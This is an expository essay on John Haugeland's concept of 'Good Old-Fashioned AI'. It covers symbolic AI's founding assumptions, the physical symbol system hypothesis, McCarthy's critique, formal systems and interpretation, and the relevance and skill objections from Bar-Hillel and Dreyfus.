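# Haugeland's "Good Old-Fashioned AI": the founding assumptions of symbolic AI

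## What Haugeland meant by "Good Old-Fashioned AI"

In 1985, the American philosopher John Haugeland gave the name "Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence", or GOFAI, to a theory of the mind. According to the theory, people act intelligently because they reason, and reasoning is the automatic manipulation of symbols inside the head. Computers also manipulate symbols automatically, so the theory gives its supporters reason to expect that a computer with the right program could think. Many writers now use the label more loosely for symbolic AI, which covers all methods that apply rules, logic or search to explicit, human-readable symbols, whether or not anyone offers them as an account of the mind. Much of the disagreement over GOFAI comes from these two uses of the term.

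The Logic Theorist, a program that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote in the mid-1950s, is a fair example of the early work. It searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program stored formulas as structures of symbols and worked backwards from its target, the theorem to be proved. If the target was B, it could look through its axioms and earlier theorems for one of the form "A implies B", make A the new target, and continue until it reached a formula it already had. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, Shaw eventually ran it on a computer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, where it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems and found a new and better proof of Theorem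 2.85.

The Logic Theorist's makers meant it to mimic human skills as well as prove theorems, as Popular Science recounts, and people still disagree about whether it mirrored the human mind. Newell and Simon titled their 1963 paper on a later program, the General Problem Solver, *GPS, a Program that Simulates Human Thought*. Haugeland's term refers to their opinion about human thought, and someone can admire the Logic Theorist's 38 proofs without having any opinion about how mathematicians think.

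Haugeland (1945–2010) taught philosophy at the University of Pittsburgh and later at the University of Chicago. He edited *Mind Design* (1981), a collection of papers on the philosophy of AI, and four years later published *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*, a book for readers with no technical training. The publisher describes the book's main purpose as deciding between humanists who found thinking machines preposterous and enthusiasts who thought they were nearly here, with each side sure that only a fanatic could disagree. Haugeland took neither side at the outset. He thought the idea that human thinking and machine computing are "radically the same" was a very good one that might be right but could just as well be wrong.

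### The two claims

On page 113 of the book Haugeland lists what he takes to be essential to every GOFAI theory:

1. People can deal with things intelligently because they can think about them reasonably. Thinking here includes thinking below the level of consciousness.
2. This capacity for reasonable thought is a faculty for internal "automatic" symbol manipulation.

GOFAI depends on both claims, but a person can hold either without the other. Descartes put reason at the centre of human intelligence but denied that any mechanism could do the reasoning. A critic could grant that reasoning is symbol manipulation and still doubt that it explains much of what people do intelligently, since riding a bicycle does not look like drawing conclusions. The word "automatic" means that the manipulation runs by itself, with no little person in the head reading the symbols and deciding what to do with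 them.

Haugeland also used "symbol" in a fairly exact sense. The computer scientist John McCarthy's draft *Review of John Haugland's "Artificial Intelligence"* (1987) quotes several of Haugeland's key sentences, including one from page 93 on the sense in which thoughts are symbolic. Haugeland meant that thoughts belong to a system that shares two features with languages. Its basic symbols have arbitrary meanings, just as the word "cat" has nothing catlike about it, and the meaning of a complex symbol depends on its parts and how they fit together. The system could otherwise be vastly different from any spoken language, and Haugeland did not mean that people think in English.

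Haugeland traced GOFAI's theory of thought to the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Haugeland's essay *Semantic engines* (1981), written before he had the label, opens with Hobbes's remark that reasoning is but reckoning, and in 1985 he described the theory as essentially Hobbes's. The lecture notes *Tuesday 1/30*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, give the passage he had in mind. Hobbes wrote that when a man reasons, he adds parcels into a sum or subtracts one sum from another. When he reasons in words, he joins the names of parts to reach the name of the whole, or takes the name of one part from the name of the whole to reach the name of what remains. Plenty of philosophers had thought of the mind as handling ideas, but Hobbes specified that it did so by operating on separate items, as arithmetic does. The proposal began to catch on only three centuries later,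 with electronic computers. Haugeland attributed the delay mainly to three philosophical puzzles: how a mind could act on matter, how meanings could guide thought without a little person inside to understand them, and how anyone could test claims about thoughts. He wrote that the comparison with computers could be seen as resolving all three at once.

Symbolic AI shares ideas with earlier philosophy such as Hobbes's *Leviathan*, but that philosophy probably did not influence it. McCarthy, who had been in the field from its beginning, found it hard to trace any effect of this philosophy on AI research. He thought researchers took their direction almost entirely from their experience with computers. This does not weaken Haugeland's point much, because two people can hold the same theory without one having read the other.

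Haugeland insisted on page 112 that the thesis is empirical: it "actually says something about the world that could be false." If "computation" covers anything that any physical system does, then saying that thinking is computation explains nothing, because the same is true of every physical process. GOFAI makes the more specific claim that, at some level of description, there are symbols in a person's head and rules by which they change, and investigators could in principle find that there are none. In 1981 Haugeland had already counted testability among the attractions of the computational approach. An observer can always invent some set of beliefs and desires to explain what an animal does, and has no independent way to check the invention. With a chess-playing machine, however, there seems to be a right answer about which reasoning it went through on a given move. Haugeland made a similar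 point in an interview published in 2006, Pagondiotis and Haugeland's *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, where he said that the old idea of intelligence could support a science only once researchers had a way to frame and test hypotheses. Programs gave them that way, while brain science at the time was too "low level" to help.

### What he left out

On page 5 of the book, Haugeland says he will discuss AI only as a branch of cognitive science, the study of the mind as a processor of information. He writes that the only theoretical reason to take AI more seriously than stories about clockwork men is the suggestion that our own minds work on computational principles. He therefore sets aside commercial ventures such as expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, because they "make no pretense of developing or applying psychological principles."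 He also sets aside the possibility that computers might have an alien kind of intellect, like a Martian's or a squid's. He suspects that our concept of intelligence has a built-in human bias, and that without it we would not know what we were talking about.

Later writers have largely reversed the exclusion of expert systems. *Theory of Cognitive Relativity* (2018) cites Haugeland's book for the term GOFAI and gives expert systems with a network of production rules (the if-then rules just mentioned) as its example. *Don't Forget Imagination!* (2025) applies the label to symbolic methods based on mathematical logic in general, and presents it as an unflattering name they got because they performed so much worse than neural networks.

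In a 2006 interview, Haugeland explained that he called the approach "old-fashioned" because it was going out of fashion. It had dominated AI, cognitive psychology and linguistics for about 25 years, but by the mid-1980s many younger scientists were turning to connectionism, which explains or builds intelligence with networks of simple units whose connection strengths are learned. By the time of the interview, he also described GOFAI a little differently, as the first serious attempt to build machines with the general, flexible intelligence of ordinary people. He said this intelligence had two components: a lot of factual knowledge about the world, and a flexible ability to think using that knowledge. His two claims of 1985 had not emphasized stored knowledge or building something. Expert systems still fall outside the later description, because a program that diagnoses one class of diseases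 isn't expected to have an ordinary person's flexibility.

### Necessary, sufficient, or both

Newell and Simon published a thesis closely related to Haugeland's about a decade before him. Their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, defines a physical symbol system as a machine that produces a changing collection of symbol structures. The symbols are physical patterns that combine into expressions, and the machine has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the machine can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The physical symbol system hypothesis, published in 1976, is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action."

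Newell and Simon use "necessary" to mean that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. They use "sufficient" to mean that any large enough physical symbol system can be organized to show general intelligence, though a large system with the wrong organization may show none. "General intelligent action" means action with the same scope as human action, in which behaviour suits the system's ends and adapts to the demands of its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity. Like Haugeland, they call the hypothesis empirical and say that it "could indeed be false." They compare it to the germ theory of disease, a short general statement from which scientists learn what kind of cause to look for.

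Haugeland's two claims are about people, so they are narrower than the necessity half of the hypothesis. If they are true, human beings are symbol manipulators, as the necessity half implies, but other intelligent beings need not be. To get sufficiency, we also have to assume that it makes no difference what the symbols are made of. Then, if intelligence comes from reasoning, and reasoning just is the manipulation of symbols, a machine that carries out the same manipulations reasons too. Believers in GOFAI accept this assumption, so in practice they also hold the sufficiency claim, but they derive it from a theory about people. *Interaction and resistance* (2016) instead takes the core of GOFAI to be that symbol processing is sufficient for intelligence, "or perhaps even necessary". This is a natural reading for someone who wants to build machines, but it makes secondary the theory about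 people, which Haugeland thought made the subject interesting.

Newell and Simon's position differs from Haugeland's in what would refute it. A generally intelligent machine that was not a symbol system would refute Newell and Simon's claim that symbol systems are necessary for general intelligence, but it would not affect Haugeland's two claims, which are about people. Proof that people do not reason with internal symbols would refute both the necessity claim and Haugeland's account, though symbol systems could still be sufficient for general intelligence.

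In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, AI's best-known early critic, described a similar idea, the "psychological assumption" that we can view the mind as a device that operates on bits of information by formal rules. This too is a claim about human minds, so it concerns necessity. It is closest to Haugeland's claim about symbol manipulation, but it is looser, since a bit of information need not be a symbol that stands for a cat or a mat. It also lacks the further claim that intelligence is due to reasoning. In a separate chapter, Dreyfus discussed the "epistemological assumption" that rules can reproduce intelligent behaviour even if people do not follow any such rules themselves, which is almost exactly the view held by Haugeland's sharpest reader inside AI.

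### The quarrel over the definition

McCarthy named the field "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s and spent his career trying to make machines reason with mathematical logic. His verdict on Haugeland's book changed as he drafted his review. He began the February 1987 draft by saying that Haugeland has the "very idea" of AI essentially correct. A month later he had a new opening, which starts with "Alas" and says that Haugeland has got it wrong. The main objection was already in his notes of December 1986, so he seems to have changed his mind only about how much it mattered.

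McCarthy objects that Haugeland treats AI as a branch of biology, concerned with how people think, when it is a branch of computer science. For McCarthy, AI studies how a machine should decide what to do to reach its goals, given limited information and computing power. He compares it to linear programming, the mathematics of maximizing a linear function under linear constraints, which nobody thinks depends on a theory of the brain. On this view, AI needs only the claim that intelligent behaviour "can be realized computationally". He leaves the question of how far human thought is digital to psychologists and physiologists, and imagines that hormones might settle some human decisions in an analog way, by their quantity. In that case, programmers could add a digital simulation of the hormones to the reasoning program, unless the simulation took too much computing power to run. McCarthy wrote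 "No, it's more like an open mathematical conjecture" next to Haugeland's statement that the thesis could be false about the world.

McCarthy also complained about the omission of expert systems and mathematical logic. He thought the powers and limits of expert systems showed the current state of AI as a science. He made his case for logic most clearly with an example from checkers. Arthur Samuel had written a program that learned how much weight to give to features of a position, such as the number of kings and control of the centre. A king can pin two of the opponent's single men against the edge of the board, and the player who allows this may lose because of it, but perhaps 30 moves later, too far ahead for the program to detect. You can tell a human player about this trick. McCarthy wanted a program that somebody could tell about it without knowing how the program worked inside, since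 otherwise teaching the machine resembles "education by brain surgery". He thought logic gave AI a chance at this, because it lets a machine take in a fact from someone who doesn't know how the machine will use it.

McCarthy otherwise thought the book was excellent. He praised Haugeland's fair-mindedness and said he had done "a marvelous job" within the limits he had set himself. McCarthy, who counted himself among AI's boosters, thought Haugeland had correctly described their standoff with the scoffers. He also agreed with Haugeland that for AI it makes no difference whether electronics, neurochemistry or a person shuffling paper by rules does the work.

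Much of the criticism is weaker given those limits. Haugeland was naming a theory of mind, which need not cover every technique used in AI. He said on page 5 which kind of AI he meant and why expert systems were not part of it. McCarthy's minimal claim is a different thesis from GOFAI, and a person can believe it while thinking GOFAI is false. But McCarthy has a point against the remark about clockwork fiction. A general account of how any agent can reach its goals with limited information would be of theoretical interest even if humans worked differently, and Haugeland gives no good reason to think otherwise.

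Other authors use the label for a set of techniques. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden uses it for classical symbolic AI as a whole. Boden (2014), in *GOFAI*, distinguishes technological AI, which aims at useful systems, from psychological AI, which aims at theories of mind, and says that both draw on GOFAI among other methods. An engineer with no interest in minds can therefore do GOFAI in Boden's sense but not in Haugeland's. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, use the label much more narrowly, for the simplest design for a logical agent, which is roughly a program that stores facts as logical sentences and deduces what to do. They object that no one can capture in logical rules every circumstance that bears on whether an action is appropriate. The difficulty is real, but Haugeland's definition does not mention deduction.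 He said in 2006 that real human thinking is much more than logical inference, and that the hope had been to generalize from logic to other kinds of symbol manipulation. A program that weighed probabilities attached to explicit symbols would not fit Russell and Norvig's description but could still fit Haugeland's.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott argued in *GOFAI Considered Harmful (And Mythical)* (2015) that Haugeland's description was incoherent and that GOFAI was a myth. If "myth" means that nobody in AI ever held such a theory, Newell and Simon are a counterexample, since they wrote that every generally intelligent system, including people, is a symbol system. The word better fits GOFAI as a loose label, because the researchers whom later writers grouped under it, including McCarthy, did not share a theory of the mind.

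## How symbol manipulation was supposed to amount to thinking

Someone who believes that it is raining, and that she needs to drive to work if it is raining, will conclude that she needs to drive to work. She seems to reach this conclusion because of what the two beliefs mean. If reasoning is symbol manipulation, something has to move the symbols in a way that fits their meanings, and it is hard to see what could do that. In *Semantic engines*, Haugeland described one option, a rule-applier in the head that understands the thoughts and directs them "like a traffic cop." But a rule-applier that understands thoughts is a little person, or homunculus, and nobody has explained how the homunculus thinks. The other option is a manipulator that ignores meanings, but Haugeland objects on page 39 of the 1985 book that its manipulations couldn't be reasoning, because "what's reasonable depends crucially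 on what the symbols mean." In *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems* (2009), the philosopher Vincent Müller used a similar dilemma to argue that the computational theory cannot explain how symbols get their meanings.

In his notes for *Review of John Haugland's "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy copied out the page 39 passage and added that paying attention to meanings leads to the regress of Achilles and the Tortoise, from a dialogue by Lewis Carroll. The Tortoise accepts P and "if P then Q", but refuses to accept Q until Achilles writes down a further premise, that anyone who accepts the first two must accept Q. The Tortoise then wants another premise to connect all three with Q, and so on without end. McCarthy concluded that "at some point the logic must be built into the machinery." A reasoner, whether a person or a machine, has to take some steps without first consulting a rule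 that permits them. A step can therefore be part of reasoning even if nothing inside the reasoner understands why the step is right. McCarthy's remark doesn't explain how steps taken blindly could keep fitting what the symbols mean, which Haugeland also needed to explain.

Haugeland wrote that a computer chess program follows rules and has reasons for its moves, yet nobody thinks there is an unexplained "compunculus" inside it. He worked out the explanation step by step in the 1981 essay, then gave automatic formal systems and semantics a chapter each in the 1985 book.

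### Games with definite moves

A formal system is like a game. To define one, you specify the tokens, the starting position and the legal moves in each position. Haugeland's example is peg solitaire, played on a cross-shaped board with 33 holes. At the start, pegs fill every hole except the one in the centre. The only legal move is to jump one peg over a neighbour into an empty hole and remove the peg it jumped over. The player tries to finish with a single peg in the centre.

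Haugeland calls a system digital if it is self-contained, perfectly definite and finitely checkable. The peg game is self-contained because nothing outside it, such as the weather or the price of pegs, affects which moves are legal. Politics and courtship are not self-contained, since almost anything could turn out to matter. The game is perfectly definite because each peg is either in a given hole or not, with no borderline cases. It is finitely checkable because a player can settle whether a move is legal by checking a finite number of things. A radio's tuning dial, by contrast, can rest anywhere between two stations, and tuning it correctly may take some judgment.

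Two digital systems can look entirely different and still be the same game. Haugeland imagines two baskets and 33 dominoes, each marked with a letter and a numeral. Every domino begins in the start basket except D4, which is in the finish basket, and the player tries to reverse this arrangement. A move takes three dominoes in sequence, such as D2, D3 and D4 or B4, C4 and D4, and switches each to the opposite basket. A move is legal only if the middle domino and one of the others are in the start basket and the third is in the finish basket.

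This is the peg game in another form. Each domino stands for the hole whose row and column match its letter and numeral, and a domino in the start basket means that its hole has a peg in it. Switching D2, D3 and D4 at the beginning then empties holes D2 and D3 and fills D4, as a jump would. Every position in one game corresponds to exactly one position in the other, and the starting positions and moves match. The peg player handles identical pegs in 33 places, while the domino player handles 33 different dominoes in two places, but the same sequence of moves wins both games.

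The Open University course text *Formal systems*, which follows Haugeland, uses "medium independence" to mean that a formal system stays the same whatever its tokens are made of. People could play chess with ships at sea, or with each square of the board in a different county. Believers in GOFAI need this property to conclude from their theory of people that machines could think.

Digital systems also stay accurate over long chains of steps. Haugeland compares betting at poker with chips and with tablespoons of coloured sand, where blue is worth a hundred, red ten and white one. Suppose a player wants to bet 613 units and can measure sand to within 2 percent. The error on the six blue spoonfuls is about 12 units, four times the value of the three white ones, so the white sand makes no practical difference. With chips the bet is exactly 613. Definite tokens keep small errors from growing as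 each part of a large system feeds others.

Finally, a formal system can have an unlimited variety of tokens and only a few rules. Haugeland's example is school algebra, whose tokens are formulas. Each formula is an arrangement of a small stock of letters and signs, and the rules apply to the arrangement, so one rule for cancelling a term that appears on both sides of an equation covers every equation with that structure. A theory of thought needs something like this, because people with finite brains can have indefinitely many thoughts.

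### Machines that make the moves

Haugeland defines a computer as an automatic formal system, a physical device that makes the moves of a formal system by itself, like a chess set that plays chess with no players. The computer's theoretical ancestor is the machine that the mathematician Alan Turing described in the 1930s. In Haugeland's slightly generalized version, a Turing machine has an unlimited number of storage bins, each holding one token, and a finite number of execution units, each with its own rule. It also has an indicator that picks out one execution unit as active, one bin as the "in" bin and one as the "out" bin. At each step, the active unit checks the token in the in-bin and, depending on what it finds, puts a token in the out-bin and resets the indicator, none of which requires any understanding.

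According to Church's thesis, named after the logician Alonzo Church, some Turing machine can imitate any automatic formal system. Mathematicians have proved this for every well-defined kind of system they know of, but they can't prove it in general because the idea of an automatic formal system is partly intuitive. Turing proved that there are universal machines, which can imitate any other Turing machine when given the right program. Together, the thesis and Turing's proof imply that one universal machine, with enough programming, can do the work of every automatic formal system. An ordinary digital computer is a universal machine except that its memory is limited. John Searle, one of the best-known critics of the computational theory, accepts this much. Searle (2002) gives the example of long division, which he and a computer can do by the same algorithm, though only he does it consciously.

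Universality applies to formal systems, and Haugeland warned against extending it to everything physical. A computer can simulate how shadows will fall on a building because light travels in straight lines and only a few surfaces matter. He thought nobody could do the same for a laboratory rat full of strange drugs, since billions of subtle interactions might be relevant. Knowing the equations that each atom obeys doesn't make the simulation feasible, because one rat has more molecules than the number of minicomputers that would fill the earth. McCarthy's suggestion that programmers could add simulated hormones to a reasoning program would work if only the quantities of a few hormones mattered, but perhaps not if the hormones acted as messily as the drugs in the rat.

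When one machine imitates another, the same physical object is both machines. Programmers usually write for a machine that is more convenient than the hardware, such as one that obeys the programming language LISP, and the hardware imitates that machine, often through several layers. Haugeland concludes that an object is a particular machine only at a particular level of description, and that no level gives the one correct answer to what it "really" is. At one level a computer shuffles ones and zeros, but a few levels up the same object may be moving chess pieces or formulas, with no numbers involved. So he thinks it is foolish to say that computers only shuffle ones and zeros.

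Theories of the mind can use levels too. *Representation in classical computational theories*, a chapter of William Ramsey's book *Representation Reconsidered*, borrows three levels from the vision scientist David Marr. The top level specifies the task, such as adding numbers. The middle level specifies the operations on symbols that accomplish it, and the bottom level is the wiring or the neurons. GOFAI theories are about the middle level, so a neuroscientist who finds nothing that looks like a symbol in the firing of single neurons has not refuted them. This also makes the theories harder to test, because a critic has to show that there are no symbols at any level.

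### Choosing among the legal moves

In most interesting formal systems, several moves are legal at once, but a machine's current state must completely determine its next step. Haugeland suggests thinking of the machine as two smaller machines, one that lists the legal moves and one that picks from the list. He calls designing the second the control problem, and it is usually the harder job. A beginner at chess can easily list the 30 or 35 legal moves in an average position, but is much worse than a world champion at choosing among them.

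A machine might try to look ahead to the end of the game. Haugeland assumes an average of 31.6 options per turn, so a full move, with one turn for each side, has about a thousand possible combinations (31.6 × 31.6). Looking five moves ahead means considering 10¹⁵ combinations, and a typical game of forty moves has 10¹²⁰. By comparison, fewer than 10¹⁸ seconds have passed since the universe began. Researchers call this rapid growth, in which each turn multiplies the total again, the combinatorial explosion.

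These estimates were not new. *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (Hsu, 2013), a set of lecture slides on the work of the mathematician Claude Shannon, gives nearly the same figures, about 30 legal moves per position and 10¹²⁰ variations. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) had already distinguished "type A" programs, which examine every continuation, from "type B" programs, which follow only selected ones. Haugeland shows how much selection reduces the search. If the machine could narrow its options to three per turn, five full moves would involve 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, which is too many for a person to go through consciously but easy for a computer.

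There is no infallible way to tell which three moves to keep, since a move that looks terrible may turn out to be brilliant. The machine has to use heuristics, rules of thumb that usually give a good result but don't guarantee one. An algorithm is a procedure that does guarantee the result, like the school method for multiplying whole numbers. Whether a rule is a heuristic or an algorithm often depends on the goal. "Never trade your queen for a pawn" is only a heuristic for finding the best move, because a queen sacrifice sometimes wins, but it is an algorithm for avoiding that trade, because it works every time. A computer can therefore follow heuristics perfectly and still play bad chess. For the same reason, a common argument against GOFAI fails when it concludes from people's many mistakes that they can't be following rules automatically.

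The control problem arises for reasoning as well as for games. The rules of logic allow endless valid but pointless steps, such as inferring "it is raining or Paris is in Peru" from "it is raining". Newell, Simon and Shaw's Logic Theorist avoided many such steps by working backwards from the theorem it had to prove. In chess and theorem proving, programmers can define success exactly before they look for heuristics, because they know what a checkmate or a proof is. Haugeland points out that nobody can define a good poem or a normal conversation as exactly.

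### Giving the tokens a meaning

So far the tokens mean nothing. The Open University's *Interpreted automatic formal systems* illustrates this with chess, where a knight's only "meaning" is the set of moves that the rules allow it. An interpretation in Haugeland's sense is a systematic assignment of meanings to tokens, and it has to connect them to something outside the game. McCarthy joked in his notes that the future world champion Capablanca "succeeded in interpreting chess" at the age of three, but Capablanca had worked out how the pieces move, which is not an interpretation in this sense.

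Haugeland asks how anyone could tell that an assignment is the right one. He imagines finding a machine that prints rows of ordinary digits and arithmetical signs. On the usual reading, its outputs are gibberish. But as far as the machine's rules are concerned, the digits and signs are only marks, and they could be in code. In his first code, "=" stands for nine, "5" for "divided by", "1" for "equals" and "÷" for eight, so that "=5=1÷" becomes 9 ÷ 9 = 8. In his second, "=" stands for one, "5" for "plus", "1" for "equals" and "÷" for two, and the same output becomes 1 + 1 = 2. Here are all six outputs under both codes:

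| Output | First code | Second code |
|---|---|---|
| =5=1÷ | 9 ÷ 9 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 71÷92× | 1 = 83 + 7 | 9 = 27 ÷ 3 |
| =÷3−1−8 | 98 − 6 = 62 | 12 × 4 = 48 |
| =61=040 | 90 = 94 × 4 | 10 = 16 − 6 |
| +1−5940 | 5 = 6 ÷ 3 × 4 | 5 = 4 + 7 − 6 |
| 84−1×5= | 2 × 6 = 7 ÷ 9 | 8 − 4 = 3 + 1 |

Both codes turn the outputs into equations, but the equations are all false under the first code and all true under the second. There are more than a trillion ways to reassign the fifteen marks among their usual meanings, and nearly all of them produce nonsense, so a code that makes every output true is rare. The second code also helps predict what the machine will write. If a new output begins with "7401", nobody could guess the rest from the shapes alone, but someone with the second code reads "9 − 6 =" and can predict that the next mark will be "×", which stands for three. Haugeland takes this to show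 that the second code really connects the marks with numbers. He also argues that interpreting something means making sense of it, so the first code isn't an interpretation. He would accept an occasional false output, but if the outputs are false at random, the marks stop meaning anything.

An interpretation has to cover how tokens combine as well as what each one means. The Open University's example is a system of fourteen letters in which the string "bkfnb" produces "b". Under the code its author presents as correct, this reads as 3 + 6 / 3 with the answer 3. That is true only if you work from left to right. If you divide first, as is the usual convention, the answer is 5.

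### How blind rules can respect meaning

The code shows what the marks mean, but it doesn't explain why a machine that operates without reference to numbers should keep printing truths about them. Haugeland's explanation comes from modern logic. Suppose that each token in a system expresses a claim and each move adds a token. The rules are truth-preserving if, whenever all the existing tokens are true, any token the rules allow you to add is true as well. If the starting tokens, or axioms, are also true, following the rules can never produce a falsehood, and it takes no knowledge of what the tokens mean. In Haugeland's words, "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself." Syntax here means the purely formal side of the system, and semantics means its meanings.

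Ramsey's chapter shows how this works for the woman who has to drive to work. A machine receives the token "P", searches its memory for a token of the form "if P then Q", and writes down "Q". It responds only to the shapes of the tokens. But if "P" means that it is raining and "Q" means that she needs to drive, the machine has moved from her beliefs to her conclusion, and the conclusion is true if the beliefs are. Haugeland adopted Daniel Dennett's term "semantic engine" for an automatic formal system whose interpreted tokens keep making sense in this way. The same guarantee lets mathematicians rely on computer-checked proofs.

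This was the answer to the puzzle on page 39. The manipulator ignores meanings, so there is no homunculus. Its manipulations can still count as reasoning because the rules suit the meanings so well that they produce results someone who understood the symbols would accept. Haugeland defines reasoning on the computational model as the "manipulation of meaningful symbols according to rational rules," a phrase Ramsey quotes from the same page, so the rationality is in the rules and the machine only has to follow them.

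This answer is good, but it covers less than it may seem to. It assumes that the symbols have meanings, and critics who raised the problem of original intentionality asked whether symbols have any meaning beyond what we give them. The guarantee also holds in only one direction. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent formal system of arithmetic can prove every arithmetical truth, though Haugeland reports that most people thought this made no difference to cognitive science. Ramsey objects instead to treating a computer's symbols as counterparts of everyday beliefs, as the example of the drive to work does. He thinks the symbols can represent things without being anything like beliefs.

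If this account holds for thought in general, machine intelligence is possible. People would be semantic engines, systems that manipulate symbols by formal rules and thereby respect what the symbols mean. A universal machine with the right program could imitate any person step by step. It wouldn't need a separate capacity for understanding, because following the rules would be enough to respect the meanings, as it would be in a person.

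### Where truth is not enough

Haugeland saw that the guarantee of preserving truth applies only to a narrow part of thought. People are "both less and much more than automatic truth-preservers," he wrote. Questions, commands and most jokes are neither true nor false, and even a true statement can be a stupid thing to say. If you ask a machine for the capital of Illinois, "Springfield" and "I don't know" are both sensible replies. "Chicago" is false, but it makes much more sense than an irrelevant truth such as "2 + 7 = 9". So outside logic and mathematics, Haugeland judged an interpretation by whether the outputs make reasonable sense given the earlier inputs and outputs.

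Haugeland lists some of what this involves. The system should draw obvious conclusions, including common-sense ones, and drop beliefs that conflict. Its reports should fit its surroundings. For example, if a rabbit runs past and the system adds a token that we have been reading as "Lo, a flaming giraffe", we have probably misread the token. The system should answer the question it was asked, and it shouldn't offer to sell the planet Mars or propose marriage to its own spouse. Most of these conditions are matters of degree, and a system can occasionally break some of them and merely look foolish.

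A logician can prove that a rule is truth-preserving, meaning that it will never lead from truths to a falsehood, whatever the subject and whoever is listening. Nobody had a rule that would never lead from a sensible conversation to a silly remark, because whether a remark is silly depends on who is speaking, what they have already said and what is going on around them. The peg game works as a formal system because it excludes all such context. Haugeland half-jokingly called the missing property "nonasininity-preservation". He admitted that it was not at all clear what this would be, and called the problem one of the deepest facing cognitive science.

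## Where the theory breaks: relevance, skill and meaning

At the end of his 1981 essay *Semantic engines*, Haugeland sorted the objections to the computational theory into two strategies. Critics who use the "hollow shell" strategy grant that a semantic engine might behave perfectly, but argue that it still wouldn't understand anything because it would lack consciousness or some other inner quality. Critics who use the "poor substitute" strategy deny that it will ever behave that well. Haugeland compared the first strategy to complaining that a drink made from coal tar wouldn't be wine however it tasted, and the second to complaining that nobody could make it taste like wine.

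Haugeland thought the poor substitute strategy much more likely to succeed. Computers did well at games and technical tasks, where the relevant considerations are few and well defined, but he left open whether everyday intelligence is of the same sort. The strategy depends more on experimental results than the hollow shell strategy does, so the performance of later machines can count against it.

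### The box in the pen

In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation, gave an example that both Dreyfus and Haugeland took up. Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A translator has to know whether "pen" means a playpen or a fountain pen, since most other languages have different words for the two. English readers choose the playpen without effort because they know that a toy box won't fit inside a fountain pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could do the same. He called the idea of giving the computer a universal encyclopedia "utterly chimerical", as Dreyfus reports in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), the third edition of his 1972 book.

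The program could easily store the sizes of boxes, playpens and fountain pens. But it would also have stored what they are made of, what they cost and who uses them, and it would somehow have to determine that size is what matters here. It might try combinations of facts until one settled the question, but as Haugeland explained in a 2006 interview (Pagondiotis and Haugeland), there are too many combinations. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, guessed that a machine would need about 100,000 elements of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations. That many facts form about 5 billion pairs and 167 trillion sets of three. Minsky thought a million facts might be enough for a very great intelligence, but that tenfold increase would produce a hundred times as many pairs and a thousand times as many sets of three. Adding a fact to help with one sentence therefore makes the search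 longer for all the others. Minsky admitted that the programs of the 1960s would "bog down inexorably as the information files grow."

Programmers could program the machine to compare sizes whenever one thing is in another. This rule fails on Haugeland's variant: "They never found the microfilm. The box was in the pen." Here the box may be tiny and the pen a fountain pen. Size still matters, but the usual size of a box is the wrong fact, and the clue is in the previous sentence. In a long conversation or a short story, the clue could be almost anywhere. Haugeland called this relevance problem the defining problem of GOFAI. AI researchers struggled with it for at least a generation from about 1970, and he judged their results "never better than dismal."

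### What Dreyfus thought was missing

Dreyfus had a similar variant, in which somebody whispers Bar-Hillel's sentence in a James Bond film. He thought Bar-Hillel was wrong to rest his case on the sheer number of facts that people know. A machine could derive endless facts from a limited stock, and better storage might someday let it find the ones it needed. For Dreyfus, the deeper trouble was that the situation determines which facts matter and what they signify, and he doubted that a situation is itself a collection of facts. He thought AI researchers were optimistic because they took four assumptions for granted:

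1. **Biological:** the brain processes information in discrete operations, using some equivalent of on/off switches.
2. **Psychological:** the mind operates on bits of information according to formal rules.
3. **Epistemological:** formal, logical terms can express everything that people understand.
4. **Ontological:** the world consists of facts that are independent of each other and of any situation.

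GOFAI doesn't need the biological assumption, because its symbols belong to a higher level of description than neurons. Dreyfus pointed out that a brain made of switches could still be a randomly connected network with no heuristic program. He thought the ontological assumption was the deepest, and his argument about rules explains why.

If all intelligent behaviour follows rules, then recognizing that a rule applies to the present case takes another rule, which takes a further rule to apply, and so on without end. Dreyfus took this argument from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Dreyfus and his opponents agree that people and machines must at some point act without a further rule. A computer can do so when it detects a definite feature that needs no interpretation, such as a hole in a punched card. Dreyfus thought that people stop needing rules wherever the practical situation makes the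 right response obvious. If the world isn't made up of features that mean the same thing in every situation, the computer's method won't work for most of what people do.

He illustrated this with McCarthy's attempt to treat "being at home" as a physical state. A woman in her backyard is at home although she isn't in the house. Someone who has bought a house but hasn't moved in can stand in its kitchen without being at home.

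A programmer who lists the features that identify each kind of situation, so that the machine can tell a spy story from a nursery, must first choose which features to list. We know that people's clothes can help to identify a social occasion and that the number of insects in the room usually doesn't, because we already understand social occasions in general. Dreyfus argued that recognizing each context requires understanding a broader one in this way, until we reach human life as a whole. We take human life for granted because we are people, rather than recognizing it from a list of features.

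By 1992 Dreyfus was describing this background as know-how, mostly skills for dealing with people and things. He relied on his brother Stuart's account of learning, in which beginners at chess apply rules about material and control of the centre, more experienced players notice that the king's side is weak, and a grandmaster usually just sees the right move. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, argued that people who learned to tie their shoelaces by a rule must still follow it unconsciously. Dreyfus replied that, by this reasoning, anyone who learned to cycle with training wheels must now be using invisible ones.

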